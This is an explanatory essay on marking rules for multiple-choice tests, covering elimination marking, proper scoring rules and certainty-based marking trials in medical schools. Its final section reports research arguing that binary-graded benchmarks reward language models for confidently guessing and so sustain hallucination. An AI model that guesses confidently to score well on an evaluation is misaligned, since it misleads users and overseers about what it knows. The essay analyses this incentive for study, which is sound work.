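Students are less keen on elimination marking when the alternative carries no penalty. Newton, Furby and colleagues (2025), in *Negatively Marked Elimination-Format Multiple-Choice Questions Are Associated with High Cognitive Load*, compared it with ordinary number-right questions in three studies. In the first, 64 science undergraduates recruited online answered 40 general science questions, half in each format. They rated the mental effort at 7.34 out of 9 for elimination marking and 4.80 for number-right questions. 78% preferred number-right questions, although on a typical question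 more students earned some credit with elimination marking (70%) than with number-right marking (65%).

Unfamiliarity with elimination marking may explain part of this preference. The second study surveyed 90 Swansea students who had taken real examinations with elimination marking, and their preference was weaker, with 53% favouring number-right questions and 32% elimination marking. Only 13% of the students invited completed the survey.

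For the third study, Newton and colleagues removed the penalty and recruited 50 new participants. Rated effort for elimination marking fell to 6.68, but 72% still preferred number-right questions. The gap in effort between the formats shrank from 2.5 points to 1.5, so most of the original gap seems to come from having to judge every option. Removing the penalty also meant that guessing was rewarded again. Participants would have earned one point for each wrong option they struck out and nothing if they struck out the right answer. Someone who knew nothing could strike out two options at random and average 30% of the full mark, compared with 20% from guessing on a number-right question.

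These online participants had no grade at stake, so their ratings may not reflect how a penalty feels in a graded examination. The studies are still more consistent than their titles suggest, because the Swansea students in 2013 preferred elimination marking to single answers with a penalty, while those in 2025 were comparing it with single answers without one.

Elimination marking also takes time. The Leuven students agreed strongly that they needed longer, and complained about filling in a circle for every rejected option even when they knew the answer. Vanderoost and colleagues did not measure reliability, and they report mixed results from earlier studies of the traditional rule. If the extra time forces an examiner to ask fewer questions, the resulting loss of reliability could cancel out what the format gains by recording partial knowledge.

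## How certainty-based marking scores stated confidence

Elimination marking records which options a candidate has ruled out, but not how strongly she favours one of those left. To find out, an examiner can ask her for a probability. In 1965, Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who treated probabilities as personal degrees of belief, proposed ways of doing this for test questions. Only the candidate knows what she believes, so the examiner needs a marking rule that gives her no reason to misreport it.

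A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the actual result into a mark. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if a forecaster maximises her expected score only by reporting her true belief. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, applied the same condition to examinations and gave a method for generating a practically unlimited number of such rules for questions with two possible answers.

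### Linear, Brier and logarithmic rules

The most obvious rule fails. Suppose the mark is simply the probability that the candidate gave to the right answer. On a question with two options, she believes that her favourite has probability p of being right, and she states r. Her expected mark is

pr + (1 − p)(1 − r) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r.

If p is above 1/2, the candidate's expected score rises with r up to r = 1, so she should claim certainty whether she is 51% or 99% sure. Shuford and Brown (1974), in *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, show that the same is true with more options. If a candidate has 100 points to spread over the options, each point can be expected to earn most on the option she thinks most likely, so she should put all 100 there, and the examiner learns no more than from a single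 tick.

The Brier rule, which comes from weather forecasting, charges the squared distance between the stated probability and what happened. A candidate who states r loses (1 − r)² if her answer is right and r² if it is wrong. Her expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Once she has chosen an answer, she cannot change the last term. The first term is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so she minimises her expected loss by stating her true confidence, which proves that the rule is proper. With several options, the examiner adds up the squared errors for all of them, and the same argument applies to each. The formula also shows how much exaggeration adds to her expected loss. If she is 70% sure, stating 80% adds only 0.01, while stating 100% adds 0.09. Researchers have also used the Brier rule as a reward in training language models.

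When a question has more than two options, the Brier rule can give a worse score to the student who put more probability on the right answer. Suppose one student gives the right answer 40% and a single wrong option 60%. Her loss is 0.72. A second student gives the right answer only 27% and spreads the rest evenly over three wrong options, and his loss is lower, at 0.71. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, calculated what would have happened if Stanford University had used an equivalent rule in five years of midterm examinations. On an average question, about 6% of students would have been involved in the most extreme reversals of this kind, and on one question 28% would have been.

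The logarithmic rule avoids this because the mark depends only on the probability the candidate gave to the right answer. With two options, her expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), which is highest when r = p. For questions with more than two options, the logarithmic rule is the only proper rule that bases the mark solely on the probability given to the right answer.

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so under a logarithmic rule, a candidate who assigns the right answer a probability of zero loses more marks than any number of right answers can restore. Shuford and Brown prevented this by not allowing probabilities below 0.01. In their scheme, scores on a two-option question ranged from about +15 to −85. But the examiner then cannot distinguish a candidate who gives an answer a one in a hundred chance from one who gives it a one in a thousand chance.

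Some instructors have used the rule without such a floor. Bickel (2010), in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, describes a graduate course whose midterm had 15 four-option questions. A fully confident right answer earned 6.67 marks, and spreading probability evenly over the options earned nothing. Students who gave a right answer zero probability scored minus infinity and had to drop the course or take an F. Students could sign a "safe harbor" statement that replaced every zero with a small probability of their own choosing, such as 0.001. At that value, a fully confident wrong answer loses 26.6 marks, about what four fully confident right answers earn.

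Bickel defends this penalty by arguing that nobody forces students to claim certainty, and that an engineer whose walkway collapses will face worse consequences. His defence is reasonable in a course on decisions under uncertainty, where judging probabilities is part of the subject, but in an anatomy examination a single misread question could outweigh all the candidate's correct answers.

### The three-level scale

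Certainty-based marking usually replaces the full range of probabilities with a few levels. A. R. Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at University College London (UCL), introduced the best-known scale there in 1994. Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* describes the scale. The student gives an answer and then chooses level 1, 2 or 3. A right answer scores the same number of marks as the level chosen. A wrong answer scores 0 at level 1, −2 at level 2 and −6 at level 3.

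If p is the chance of being right, the expected marks are

- level 1: p
- level 2: 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2
- level 3: 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6.

A student's expected mark is higher at level 2 than at level 1 when the probability p of being correct is above 2/3, the solution of 4p − 2 = p. It is higher at level 3 than at level 2 when p is above 4/5, the solution of 9p − 6 = 4p − 2.

| Chance of being right | Expected mark at level 1 | Expected mark at level 2 | Expected mark at level 3 | Best level |
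|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 2.10 | 3 |

The switching points also follow from the break-even probability formula, L/(1 + L), if each step up is treated as a separate bet on the same answer. Moving from level 1 to level 2 adds 1 mark if the answer is right and subtracts 2 if it is wrong, so L = 2 and the break-even probability is 2/3. Moving from level 2 to level 3 again adds 1 mark if the answer is right but subtracts a further 4 if it is wrong, so L = 4 and the break-even probability is 4/5.

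On true-false questions, the six possible marks lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the probability the student assigned to the right answer. The scale therefore approximates the logarithmic rule, with a lowest mark of −6.

Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence-Based Marking*, criticises a similar-looking scale with penalties of 1, 2 and 3 marks, which another writer had wrongly attributed to UCL. Its expected mark is the level multiplied by (2p − 1), so level 3 is best whenever p is above 1/2, a blank is best below that, and levels 1 and 2 are never worth choosing. The scale shares this defect with the linear rule, and it would hurt students who followed a teacher's advice to choose a low level when unsure.

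The standard penalties suit true-false questions, where a student is always at least 50% sure of her favourite answer. With more options, level 1 covers everything from a blind guess up to 67% confidence. Gardner-Medwin tried penalties of 0, 1 and 4 for such questions, which move the switching points to 1/2 and 3/4. But newcomers seemed to choose levels that fitted the original scale better, based on more than 10,000 answers from people practising for a biomedical admission test under the milder penalties. Using two scales would also have been more complicated.

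Hassmén and Hunt used a finer scale in 1994, with five levels that gave 20, 54, 74, 94 or 100 marks for a right answer and 10, −8, −32, −64 or −120 for a wrong one. The switching points are about 35%, 55%, 62% and 90%, so the scale rewards honesty. Gardner-Medwin complains that hardly anyone could remember it and that some versions did not tell students the marks. Without the marks, a student cannot work out which level is best.

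All these proper rules reward a gain in certainty more when a student is already nearly certain than when she is unsure. On the three-level scale, a student who raises her chance of being right from 50% to 60% gains 0.1 marks on average, while one who goes from 90% to 100% gains 0.9. Shuford and Brown predicted that the logarithmic rule would lead students to study fewer topics more thoroughly, since they would gain most per hour by bringing each topic up to about 89% certainty. They had no data on whether students would do this, and an examiner who wants broad coverage might not want them to.

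### The same candidate, marked for certainty

The candidate in the earlier example knew the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions, could narrow another 20 to two options each and knew nothing about the remaining 20. Under certainty-based marking, the maximum is 300 marks.

| How she chooses levels | 60 known | 20 narrowed to two | 20 unknown | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 if known, level 1 otherwise | 180 | 10 | 5 | 195 |
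| Level 3 if known, blank otherwise | 180 | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| Level 2 throughout | 120 | 0 | −20 | 100 |
| Level 1 throughout | 60 | 10 | 5 | 75 |
| Level 3 throughout | 180 | −30 | −75 | 75 |

She gives the same answers in every row except the second, and expects 75 of them to be right. Claiming either the highest or the lowest certainty throughout earns her 120 fewer marks than choosing the right level for each answer. If she could not tell her sound answers from her guesses, her best choice would be level 2 throughout, which would earn 100 marks, 95 fewer than she gets by telling them apart.

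Certainty-based marking gives less credit for partial knowledge than formula scoring or number-right scoring does. A 50–50 answer earns an average of half a mark out of 3, or 17% of the maximum, compared with 33% under formula scoring and 50% under number-right scoring. The second candidate from the earlier example, who knew the same 60 answers as the first and nothing else, would expect 190 marks, compared with the first candidate's 195.

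Candidates also have no reason to leave a blank under this scale. Level 1 carries no penalty, so a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a mark on average. The candidate in the table gives up 15 marks by leaving 40 blanks. Certainty-based marking therefore rewards admitting doubt about an answer rather than withholding it. An examiner who wanted candidates to leave questions blank when unsure could remove level 1. Level 2 has a negative expected mark below p = 1/2, so a candidate with less than an even chance of being right would then do better to leave the question blank.

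### Turning the marks into grades

Raw certainty-based marks look alarmingly low. *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores* (Gardner-Medwin, 2013) reports that students who get 80% of their answers right typically earn only about 50% of the maximum. Raw marks can also cause problems in grading software. *Using certainty-based marking*, a guide for the online learning platform Moodle, says that raw grades there can reach 300%, and that the gradebook may show most students at 100% unless an administrator lifts the usual limit.

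Gardner-Medwin's remedy adds a bonus, which can be negative, to the percentage of right answers. The baseline for the bonus is the average mark the student would have earned by using the level that suits her overall success rate throughout. The bonus is a tenth of the difference between her actual average and this baseline. In Moodle's example, a student is right 80% of the time and averages 1.5 marks. Level 2 throughout would have given her 4 × 0.8 − 2, or 1.2. She is 0.3 above the baseline, so her bonus is 3 percentage points and her final score is 83%.

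The candidate with 75 right answers has a baseline of 1.0. If she chooses levels well, she averages 1.95 and her score rises to 84.5%. If she claims level 3 throughout, she averages 0.75 and her score falls to 72.5%. Bonuses are smaller in practice, typically 2 to 5 points in UCL's medical examinations, presumably because real candidates are not simply certain of some answers and guessing the rest.

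This rescaling preserves the incentive to report confidence honestly. The baseline depends on how many answers are right, not on the levels chosen, so the switching points remain at 2/3 and 4/5. But the choice of level matters less. In a test of 100 questions, a right answer adds one percentage point to the student's accuracy, while choosing level 3 instead of level 1 for a wrong answer lowers her score by only 0.6 points. Gardner-Medwin chose the factor of a tenth because it made scores most reliable in UCL's data, so another kind of examination might need a different factor.

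### How much three levels reveal about calibration

A student who chooses level 3 tells the examiner that she is more than 80% sure, but not whether she is 81% or 99% sure. In Gardner-Medwin's first trial, with medical students, 83% of level-3 answers were right, which is within the correct range of 80% to 100%. If those students felt 95% sure on average, though, they were overconfident by 12 points and the scale could not show it. Examiners can use the levels to detect gross misjudgement, such as a student who is right only 60% of the time at level 3, but not to check calibration within the range that a level covers.

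It takes many answers to detect even gross misjudgement of confidence. A student with exactly an 80% chance of being right on each of 25 level-3 answers can expect to get 20 right, with a standard deviation of 2, so a student who gets 17 may have been unlucky.

Bickel analysed 61,800 probabilities stated by 1,030 students over five semesters and found that they closely matched actual success rates over most of the range. Stated probabilities can reveal weak understanding that ordinary marking hides. On one question, 81% of a class would have chosen the right option, but the students gave it an average probability of only 69%.

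Karlsson and Lunander (2025), in *A Continuous Scoring Function for Confidence-Based Marking using Multiple Choice Questions*, tried to score confidence on a continuous scale with a rule that students could follow easily. A student who states a confidence of 0.80 and is right earns 0.80 points. The penalty for a wrong answer is set so that students maximise their expected score by stating their true confidence, so it grows without limit as stated confidence approaches 100%. On four-option questions it is 0.24 points at 50% confidence, 0.86 at 80% and 3.66 at 99%. Karlsson and Lunander capped it at 5 points for a claim of 100%. The cap slightly weakens the incentive for honesty, because students who are more than about 99.3% sure can expect a higher score by claiming 100%.

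Karlsson and Lunander tested the rule on 126 statistics students at Örebro University in Sweden, with 20 questions. The typical student was overconfident when stating high probabilities and underconfident when stating low ones. The median total was 4.5 points out of a possible 20, and the lowest was −41. They estimated that one student lost nearly 42 points through misjudged confidence alone. A rule that separates 90% confidence from 99% therefore needs penalties large enough to ruin the score of a student who misjudges these probabilities.

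### Risk aversion, pass marks and prizes

Stating true confidence is the best strategy under a proper rule only for candidates who want the highest expected score. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011), in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, note that people often depart from this aim, mainly because they dislike risk. A risk-averse student reports probabilities that are more even than her true beliefs, so that her mark depends less on which answer is right.

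Bickel used the exponential model of risk aversion to calculate how far a student should shade her answers. When the marks at stake were about as large as the student's tolerance for risk, the greatest shading was about 20 percentage points. When her tolerance was ten times as large, it was under 4 percentage points. Surprisingly, the logarithmic rule usually distorted reports least, despite its unlimited penalty. Bickel advises spreading the risk. If a midterm marked this way counts for no more than about a quarter of the course, even a very cautious student should shade her answers by no more than 3 percentage points.

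Loss aversion can have a larger effect, as it can under formula scoring. If lost marks weigh twice as much as gained ones, the three-level scale's switching points rise from 67% and 80% to 80% and 89%. A student who is 75% sure then chooses level 1 instead of level 2 and gives up a quarter of a mark on average. At any level of confidence, the most she can give up on average is 0.44 marks out of 3 per question. Gardner-Medwin reports that UCL's students used level 3 more cautiously in examinations than in voluntary exercises, but either kind of caution could explain this.

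Pass marks are more damaging to honest reporting. Suppose a candidate on the three-level scale has one question left and needs 3 more marks to pass. She should claim level 3 even if she is guessing, since no other level can earn her 3 marks. If she is one mark above the pass mark, she should choose level 1 even if she is 95% sure. Shuford and Brown give an example with the logarithmic rule, in which a student is 80% sure of each of 20 answers and wants only to pass. If she must state the same confidence every time, the best figure depends on the pass mark rather than on what she knows. She was about nine times as likely to fail if she reported honestly as if she used the best strategy.

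Number-right scoring barely has this problem, because marking the most likely option is normally the best way both to pass and to score highly. Examiners used to it may add pass marks and prizes to a certainty-based test without realising that these change how much confidence it is in candidates' interest to state. A prize for the top score encourages candidates to exaggerate their confidence, and a prize for a perfect score can be won only by doing so. Shuford and Brown's main remedy is to keep rewards roughly proportional to marks.

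The Swedish trial used a slightly different scheme, which gave students one to five points towards their final examination depending on which fifth of the class they finished in. A student who expected to finish in the lowest fifth had nothing to lose by claiming certainty, since she would receive one point however far below zero her score fell.

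## Certainty-based marking in medical schools: use and results

Gardner-Medwin's three-level scale began as a study aid. Several London physiology departments set it up in 1994 as the London Agreed Protocol for Teaching and Testing of Physiology. Gardner-Medwin and Curtin (2006) report in *Certainty-based marking at UCL and Imperial College* that the acronym was soon shortened to LAPT as other medical subjects adopted the software. Students practised on a computer and saw their mark for each answer immediately. Gardner-Medwin wanted to change how they studied. Strong students could get most answers right on a first hunch, so ordinary marking gave them little reason to check their answers, and weaker students tried to keep up by rote learning. A student who stood to lose 6 marks for a wrong answer would have a reason to justify her choice.

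From 2001 UCL also used the scale in parts of its formal examinations for medical students, partly because students wanted it. Students filled in a certainty level beside each answer on a machine-readable sheet. Gardner-Medwin noted in 1995 that UCL's medical examinations already took off as much for a wrong answer as they gave for a right one. Level 2 does the same, so the new rule mainly added a safer level and a riskier one.

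It is unclear how long UCL continued this. In 2013 Gardner-Medwin was still using its examination data to decide how to scale the scores. UCL does not seem to have published anything since then on whether or why it dropped the method from formal examinations.

Imperial College London, the project's other base, used the method for practice and teaching. *Self-tests with certainty-based-marking in early years of medical course* (Curtin and Gardner-Medwin, 2013) reports that by 2013 Imperial's medical students had about 2,100 practice questions in 58 exercises, most of them written by students. In clinical seminars, teachers linked the certainty levels to statements such as "need to confirm". But Imperial tells students that their examination scores depend only on the percentage of questions they get right. The method reached other universities mainly through Moodle, which built UCL's scale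 into its quizzes.

### Seventeen examinations at UCL

The main evidence on formal examinations comes from the method's inventor, Gardner-Medwin, who analysed 17 UCL exam papers in *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (2006). Each paper had 250 to 300 true-false questions and was taken by more than 300 first- or second-year students. The students had practised beforehand and seen feedback on their use of the certainty levels.

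Most students' success rates fell within the intended range at each level. Gardner-Medwin's slides on one examination give examples of students who missed it:

| | Right at level 1 | Right at level 2 | Right at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended range | 50–67% | 67–80% | 80–100% |
| An overconfident student | 50% | 59% | 73% |
| An underconfident student | 83% | 89% | 99% |

In that examination, 2 students (1%) were significantly overconfident and 41 (14%) significantly underconfident. The underconfident student in the table averaged 0.83 marks for each answer she gave at level 1, and the same answers would have averaged 1.47 at level 3.

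So that no one would fail through poor calibration alone, Gardner-Medwin re-marked misjudged answers as if the student had chosen the level that suited her success rate. This raised scores by an average of 1.2 percentage points across the 17 examinations. Corrections for overconfidence exceeded 2 points on 3.1% of papers, and corrections for underconfidence did so on 18%. Students who expect such a correction only have to sort their more reliable answers from their less reliable ones, without judging whether they are 67% or 80% sure.

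Gardner-Medwin measured reliability in two ways. Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of internal consistency, averaged 0.924 for certainty-based scores and 0.887 for number-right scores. The second measure, the correlation between students' scores on the odd- and even-numbered questions, averaged 0.859 with certainty-based marking and 0.814 without it.

The Spearman–Brown formula converts such gains in reliability into test length. If a test has reliability ρ, making it n times as long multiplies ρ/(1 − ρ) by n. That ratio is 12.2 for certainty-based scores and 7.8 for number-right scores, so a number-right paper would need about 55% more questions to be equally reliable, or about 465 instead of 300. An earlier analysis of six UCL examinations found alphas of 0.925 for certainty-based scores and 0.873 for number-right scores, which imply 80% more questions. Gardner-Medwin (2003), in *Dissemination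 of confidence-based assessment*, estimated the saving at roughly half the questions.

Part of this gain may have little to do with medical knowledge, since consistent timidity can raise reliability here as it can under formula scoring. Gardner-Medwin addressed this by using certainty-based scores on one half of a paper to predict the number of right answers on the other half. The correlation was 0.829, compared with 0.814 for number-right scores, a much smaller advantage. By the same formula, number-right scores would need only about 24% more questions to predict as well. That figure is fairer if an examiner wants to know only how many answers students can get right, but an examiner who also wants to reward students for judging their own answers well could argue for the larger one.

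The improvement was greatest in the bottom third of each class, where most pass-fail decisions are made. In this group, the correlation between the two halves of the exam was 0.428 for number-right scores and 0.560 for certainty-based scores. The correlation between certainty-based scores on one half and number-right scores on the other was 0.460.

All these results use the corrected scores, so they do not show how reliable the plain marks would have been. They also come from true-false questions, where there is the most luck to remove, so the gain on five-option questions would probably be smaller. Gardner-Medwin cites a 1969 review by Ahlgren in which other forms of confidence marking also raised reliability, so UCL is not the only source of evidence for at least the direction of the result.

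### Effects on learning

Certainty-based marking was originally meant to help students study better, but the most careful trial of this found no benefit. Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues (2019), in *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation*, followed 389 first-year medical and biomedical students through a four-week cell biology course at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The course included 13 computer-based practice modules. One group used certainty-based marking in the chromatin module and the other in the DNA replication module, so each group served as the other's comparison. About two weeks later, all the students sat an 88-question examination that included five questions on chromatin and six on replication. Neither group did significantly better on the topic it had practised with certainty levels.

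The researchers had also expected students to seek more help after a confident mistake, because a score of −6 came with a message advising them to see an instructor. Students did not ask for help more often, but the median conversation lasted 110 seconds instead of 90.

Students used certainty-based marking in only one module, usually sharing a computer with one or two others, and discussion with a partner may already have made them justify their answers. With nearly 200 students in each group, a large effect on the examination would probably still have shown up. Using certainty-based marking throughout a course or degree could have effects that using it in one module does not.

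Other reports of better results lack a proper comparison. *Certainty-based marking in multiple-choice assessments in physiology* (2025) describes a trial at Manipal in India, in which 195 first-year medical students answered 15 questions before and after a small-group teaching session. Their performance and certainty indices both improved significantly, but the teaching alone should have improved them. The trial is more useful as a demonstration of feasibility, since the teachers built the test with help from an AI model, Claude 3.5. At Imperial, students who used the self-tests did better in examinations than those who did not, but keen students are more likely to do optional practice, so this difference cannot be attributed to the marking either.

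### What students think of it

Students' opinions are more favourable than these results, but they vary widely. Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj (2022), in *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking*, tried the method in a voluntary 20-question revision test with 89 fifth-year students in Ljubljana. Of those who answered, 94% called it useful and 78% called it fair, but 40 of the 89 did not complete the questionnaires. Fifteen students wrote that the feedback had helped them find gaps in their knowledge. At Radboud, where 159 students answered the survey, 43% wanted more certainty-based modules and 33% did not. Forty per cent thought the method had helped their self-assessment, but only 23% expected it to raise their examination scores.

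A pilot at the University of Queensland in Australia was less encouraging. As Smrkolj and colleagues summarise it, about 60% of the respondents saw benefits, 67% said the method took them longer and about 30% thought considering their certainty was a waste of time. Only 39 students responded. Between 8% and 15% of the 400 second-year medical students took the optional quizzes each week, compared with 40% to 46% in the previous module. Something about the trial other than certainty-based marking may have put students off, because only 9% took the third week's quiz, which was an ordinary one.

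### Two trials in Iran

*Comparison of Certainty-Based Marking (CBM) and Number Right Scoring (NRS)* (Rashidi, Rezaei and Meysamie, 2025) applies both rules to the answers of 935 second-year medical students in Tehran. The students sat ten epidemiology examinations, none of which counted towards their progress. Under number-right scoring, 141 students failed and 794 passed. Certainty-based marking turned 34 of those fails into passes and 85 of the passes into fails, changing the result for about one student in eight.

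The researchers had no separate measure of competence, so the trial cannot show which rule classified those students correctly. The rise in failures from 141 to 192 is partly due to scaling, because both methods had a pass mark of 10 even though certainty-based scores averaged 12.3 out of 20 and number-right scores averaged 13.1. Rashidi and colleagues conclude that certainty-based marking gave higher average scores and pass rates, but their results show the reverse.

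In the other trial, reported in *A Comparative Study between the Conventional MCQ Scores and MCQ*, Ghadermarzi, Yazdani and colleagues gave 117 clinical students 100 questions from an American licensing examination. The students chose a certainty level for each answer and marked the questions they would have skipped under ordinary formula scoring. They answered 99% of the questions and said they would otherwise have answered 94%. The gap between the top and bottom thirds of the class was 37.3 points with certainty-based marking and 36.4 without, not a significant difference. Ghadermarzi and colleagues conclude that the method has higher validity, but they compared the two sets of scores only with each other, not with any outside measure of knowledge.

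Their marking scheme also required unusually little certainty for the higher levels. On a five-option question, a right answer at the highest level earned a full mark and a wrong one lost only a third of a mark. By the same calculation that gives thresholds of 67% and 80% for UCL's scale, a student should have moved to the middle level at about a 20% chance of being right and to the highest at about 43%, so even a student split evenly between two options did best by choosing the highest level.

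### Certainty and unsafe answers at Otago

A wrong answer in medicine may be harmless or dangerous, and neither UCL's scale nor the Iranian ones distinguish the two. *Certainty and safe consequence responses provide additional information from multiple choice question* (Tweed, Stein and colleagues, 2017) describes a test at the University of Otago in New Zealand that combined certainty with safety, and that counted. Between 2011 and 2014, 330 fifth-year medical students each answered 20 questions about clinical cases. Each question had nine possible answers and a tenth option for students who would ask someone or look up the answer.

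The certainty levels described what a doctor would do next. High certainty meant that the student would not need to consult a colleague or a reference. A panel of clinicians judged how unsafe each wrong answer would be. Certainty earned no marks in itself, but a student would fail if she gave more than two moderately or highly unsafe answers with high certainty, however many others she got right.

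The published counts give these success rates:

| Certainty | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,737 | 46% |
| Moderate | 2,867 | 58% |
| High | 1,712 | 74% |

Tweed and colleagues describe the students' certainty as appropriate because more certain answers were more often right, even among students who scored below the required standard. The certainty levels were in the right order, but students who said they would consult nobody were wrong roughly a quarter of the time, which is hard to call good calibration.

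Wrong answers given with high certainty had roughly twice the odds of being unsafe as those given with low certainty. Tweed and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that students learn what to do before they learn what not to do. Among the 176 moderately or highly unsafe answers, however, high certainty made no significant difference, and no student gave enough of them with high certainty to fail.

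These findings are better suited to feedback than to judging individuals. The clinicians agreed only modestly about which answers were unsafe, and the reliability of the 20-question tests ranged from 0.08 to 0.68. Tweed and colleagues accept that a test used for important decisions would need more questions and more judges.

### Personality, time and tactics

Gardner-Medwin found that women and men at UCL did not differ significantly in how often they were right at any certainty level, in either voluntary exercises or examinations. The data covered 190 women and 141 men, who had answered an average of about 1,000 questions in the exercises and 500 in the examinations. The finding addresses teachers' common suspicion that certainty-based marking favours bold students, particularly men. The relationship between certainty-based scores and the percentage of right answers was also almost identical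 across ethnic groups. Most of these students had practised a good deal, and Gardner-Medwin allows that there might be group differences among beginners.

Caution can still lower a student's marks, even though men and women had equal averages. In the 17 examinations, large corrections for underconfidence were about six times as common as those for overconfidence, so an examiner who used the plain marks would have left many cautious students worse off. Three of the students in Ljubljana raised this worry and wanted a smaller bonus, for the sake of overly self-critical students. Smrkolj and colleagues found that scores were unrelated to whether students were visual, auditory or other types of learner, which is what "reliability" refers to in their title. The validity of those types is disputed, and they are a poor guide to how cautious a student is.

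Gardner-Medwin's stronger reply is that UCL's previous rule, which deducted a full mark, could already hurt diffident students, who can now choose level 1 and lose nothing. This is a good argument against that penalty, but number-right scoring also lets cautious students answer without risk.

Certainty-based marking places an extra burden on candidates, which can be weighed against the gain in reliability. The Tehran examiners allowed 105 seconds for each question instead of 90, so 100 certainty-marked questions took as long as 117 ordinary ones. If UCL's students needed the same proportion of extra time, certainty-based marking would still give more reliable scores in the same time, because number-right scoring needed at least 24% more questions to match it. But the advantage would be small on that stricter measure, and it could disappear on true-false questions, where 15 seconds would be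 a larger share of the time. A quarter of the respondents at Radboud also disliked the extra mouse clicks, and several in Ljubljana expected more stress if the method were used in graded examinations.

Gardner-Medwin and Curtin argue that students cannot gain by misrepresenting their certainty, in reply to some critics who see certainty-based marking as training in how to exploit a marking scheme. This is true for anyone who wants the highest average score, but not for someone close to a pass mark. They concede that reusing published questions rewards memory even more than it would under ordinary marking, because having seen a question before is one of the best reasons to be sure of the answer.

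Students in Ljubljana objected most often that someone who gets fewer answers right can receive a better grade. Gardner-Medwin considers this right, because a lucky guess is not knowledge and a firm misconception is worse than acknowledged ignorance. The prediction of right answers at UCL gives some support to the first claim. The second is a judgement about what examinations are for, so it can't be settled statistically.

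### Why so few medical schools use it

In 2006, Gardner-Medwin called the low uptake of certainty-based marking a puzzle. The project had public money to spread the method, and one plan was for UCL students to recruit friends at other universities. Students were using the software from campus computers at more than 30 British universities, but Gardner-Medwin and Curtin found that staff outside UCL were slow to take part, despite enthusiasm at conferences.

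Poor software is one explanation for the limited use of certainty-based marking, but it cannot be the main one. Hendriks and colleagues had to write a laborious script to convert just two modules, and they called for the method to be built into the common teaching platforms. However, the Slovenian trial ran on Moodle, which is free, and Smrkolj and colleagues still describe the method as confined to a small number of faculties.

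A simpler reason, judging by the surveys, may be that students mostly like the method as a revision tool. In Ljubljana most would have welcomed it at once for revision but wanted more practice before it affected their grades, and 86% of the respondents in Queensland thought it more useful for revision than for examinations. In Tehran, where 422 students answered at least part of the survey, 67% thought that even a highly certain wrong answer should carry no penalty, although without one students would score best by always claiming the highest certainty.

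Certainty-based marking requires examiners to provide practice sessions, set new pass marks, rescale scores and perhaps correct for poor calibration. It makes scores more precise, but examiners could achieve the same gain by adding questions. Imperial's staff helped to develop the method and recommended it for study, but the college still marked its examinations by the percentage of right answers.

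### From the examination to the ward

None of these trials followed students into clinical work to test the most ambitious claim for certainty-based marking, that it teaches future doctors when to act and when to ask for help. Tweed and colleagues, whose certainty levels most closely resembled clinical decisions, say their results cannot be extrapolated to current or future practice.

Calibration may not transfer easily. Gardner-Medwin and Curtin report that students used to true-false questions tended to be overconfident when practice tests asked them to choose the single best answer from a list. They may have had less practice with that format, or they may have correctly ruled out several options and carried that confidence over to their choice among the rest. A doctor choosing between the last two diagnoses on her list could make the same mistake. If calibration weakens between question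 formats, it may weaken further with a patient, where nobody supplies the options and feedback can take weeks or never come.

More realistic questions might narrow the gap. *Formative Assessment of Diagnostic Testing in Family Medicine with Comprehensive MCQ* describes a test in which sixth-year students chose laboratory tests and scans from a comprehensive list, much as doctors do when ordering by computer, and then stated their certainty. Their scores correlated with scores on the faculty's standard examination and were more spread out. But the correlation shows only that the two examinations agree, and a wider spread does not by itself make a ranking more accurate.

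To show that the training carries over to clinical work, researchers would have to assign some students to long practice with certainty levels and others to ordinary questions, and observe how often each group sought help when they needed it. Even a well-calibrated student would still have to learn that the certainty needed to act depends on the harm a mistake could do. On UCL's scale, the highest level always gives the best expected mark above 80% certainty, but a doctor who is 80% sure may reasonably prescribe a mild skin cream and should check before giving a drug that could stop the patient's heart.

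## The argument that binary grading teaches language models to guess

Developers of language models face the same choice of marking rule as examiners. A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, and can then write answers to questions. Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and leaderboards rank them by score. Most benchmarks use number-right scoring, known in this field as binary grading, so an abstention such as "I don't know" scores no more than a wrong answer.

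Language models sometimes confidently state plausible falsehoods, which is called hallucination. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. The paper argues that such guesses persist because most benchmarks reward them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for *Nature* and adds an experiment.

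The first half of the argument concerns why errors arise in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict words. Spelling follows patterns, but no pattern links a person's name to a birthday. A model that has learned that sentences about birthdays end in dates will supply a date even for people whose birthdays it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that occur exactly once indicates how much has not yet been observed. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. It should rarely get capital cities wrong, because they appear often in the text. The result holds even if the text contains no mistakes, but only while the model's probabilities match those of the text. Later training can change those probabilities,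 and Vempala says in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

### Why abstaining never pays

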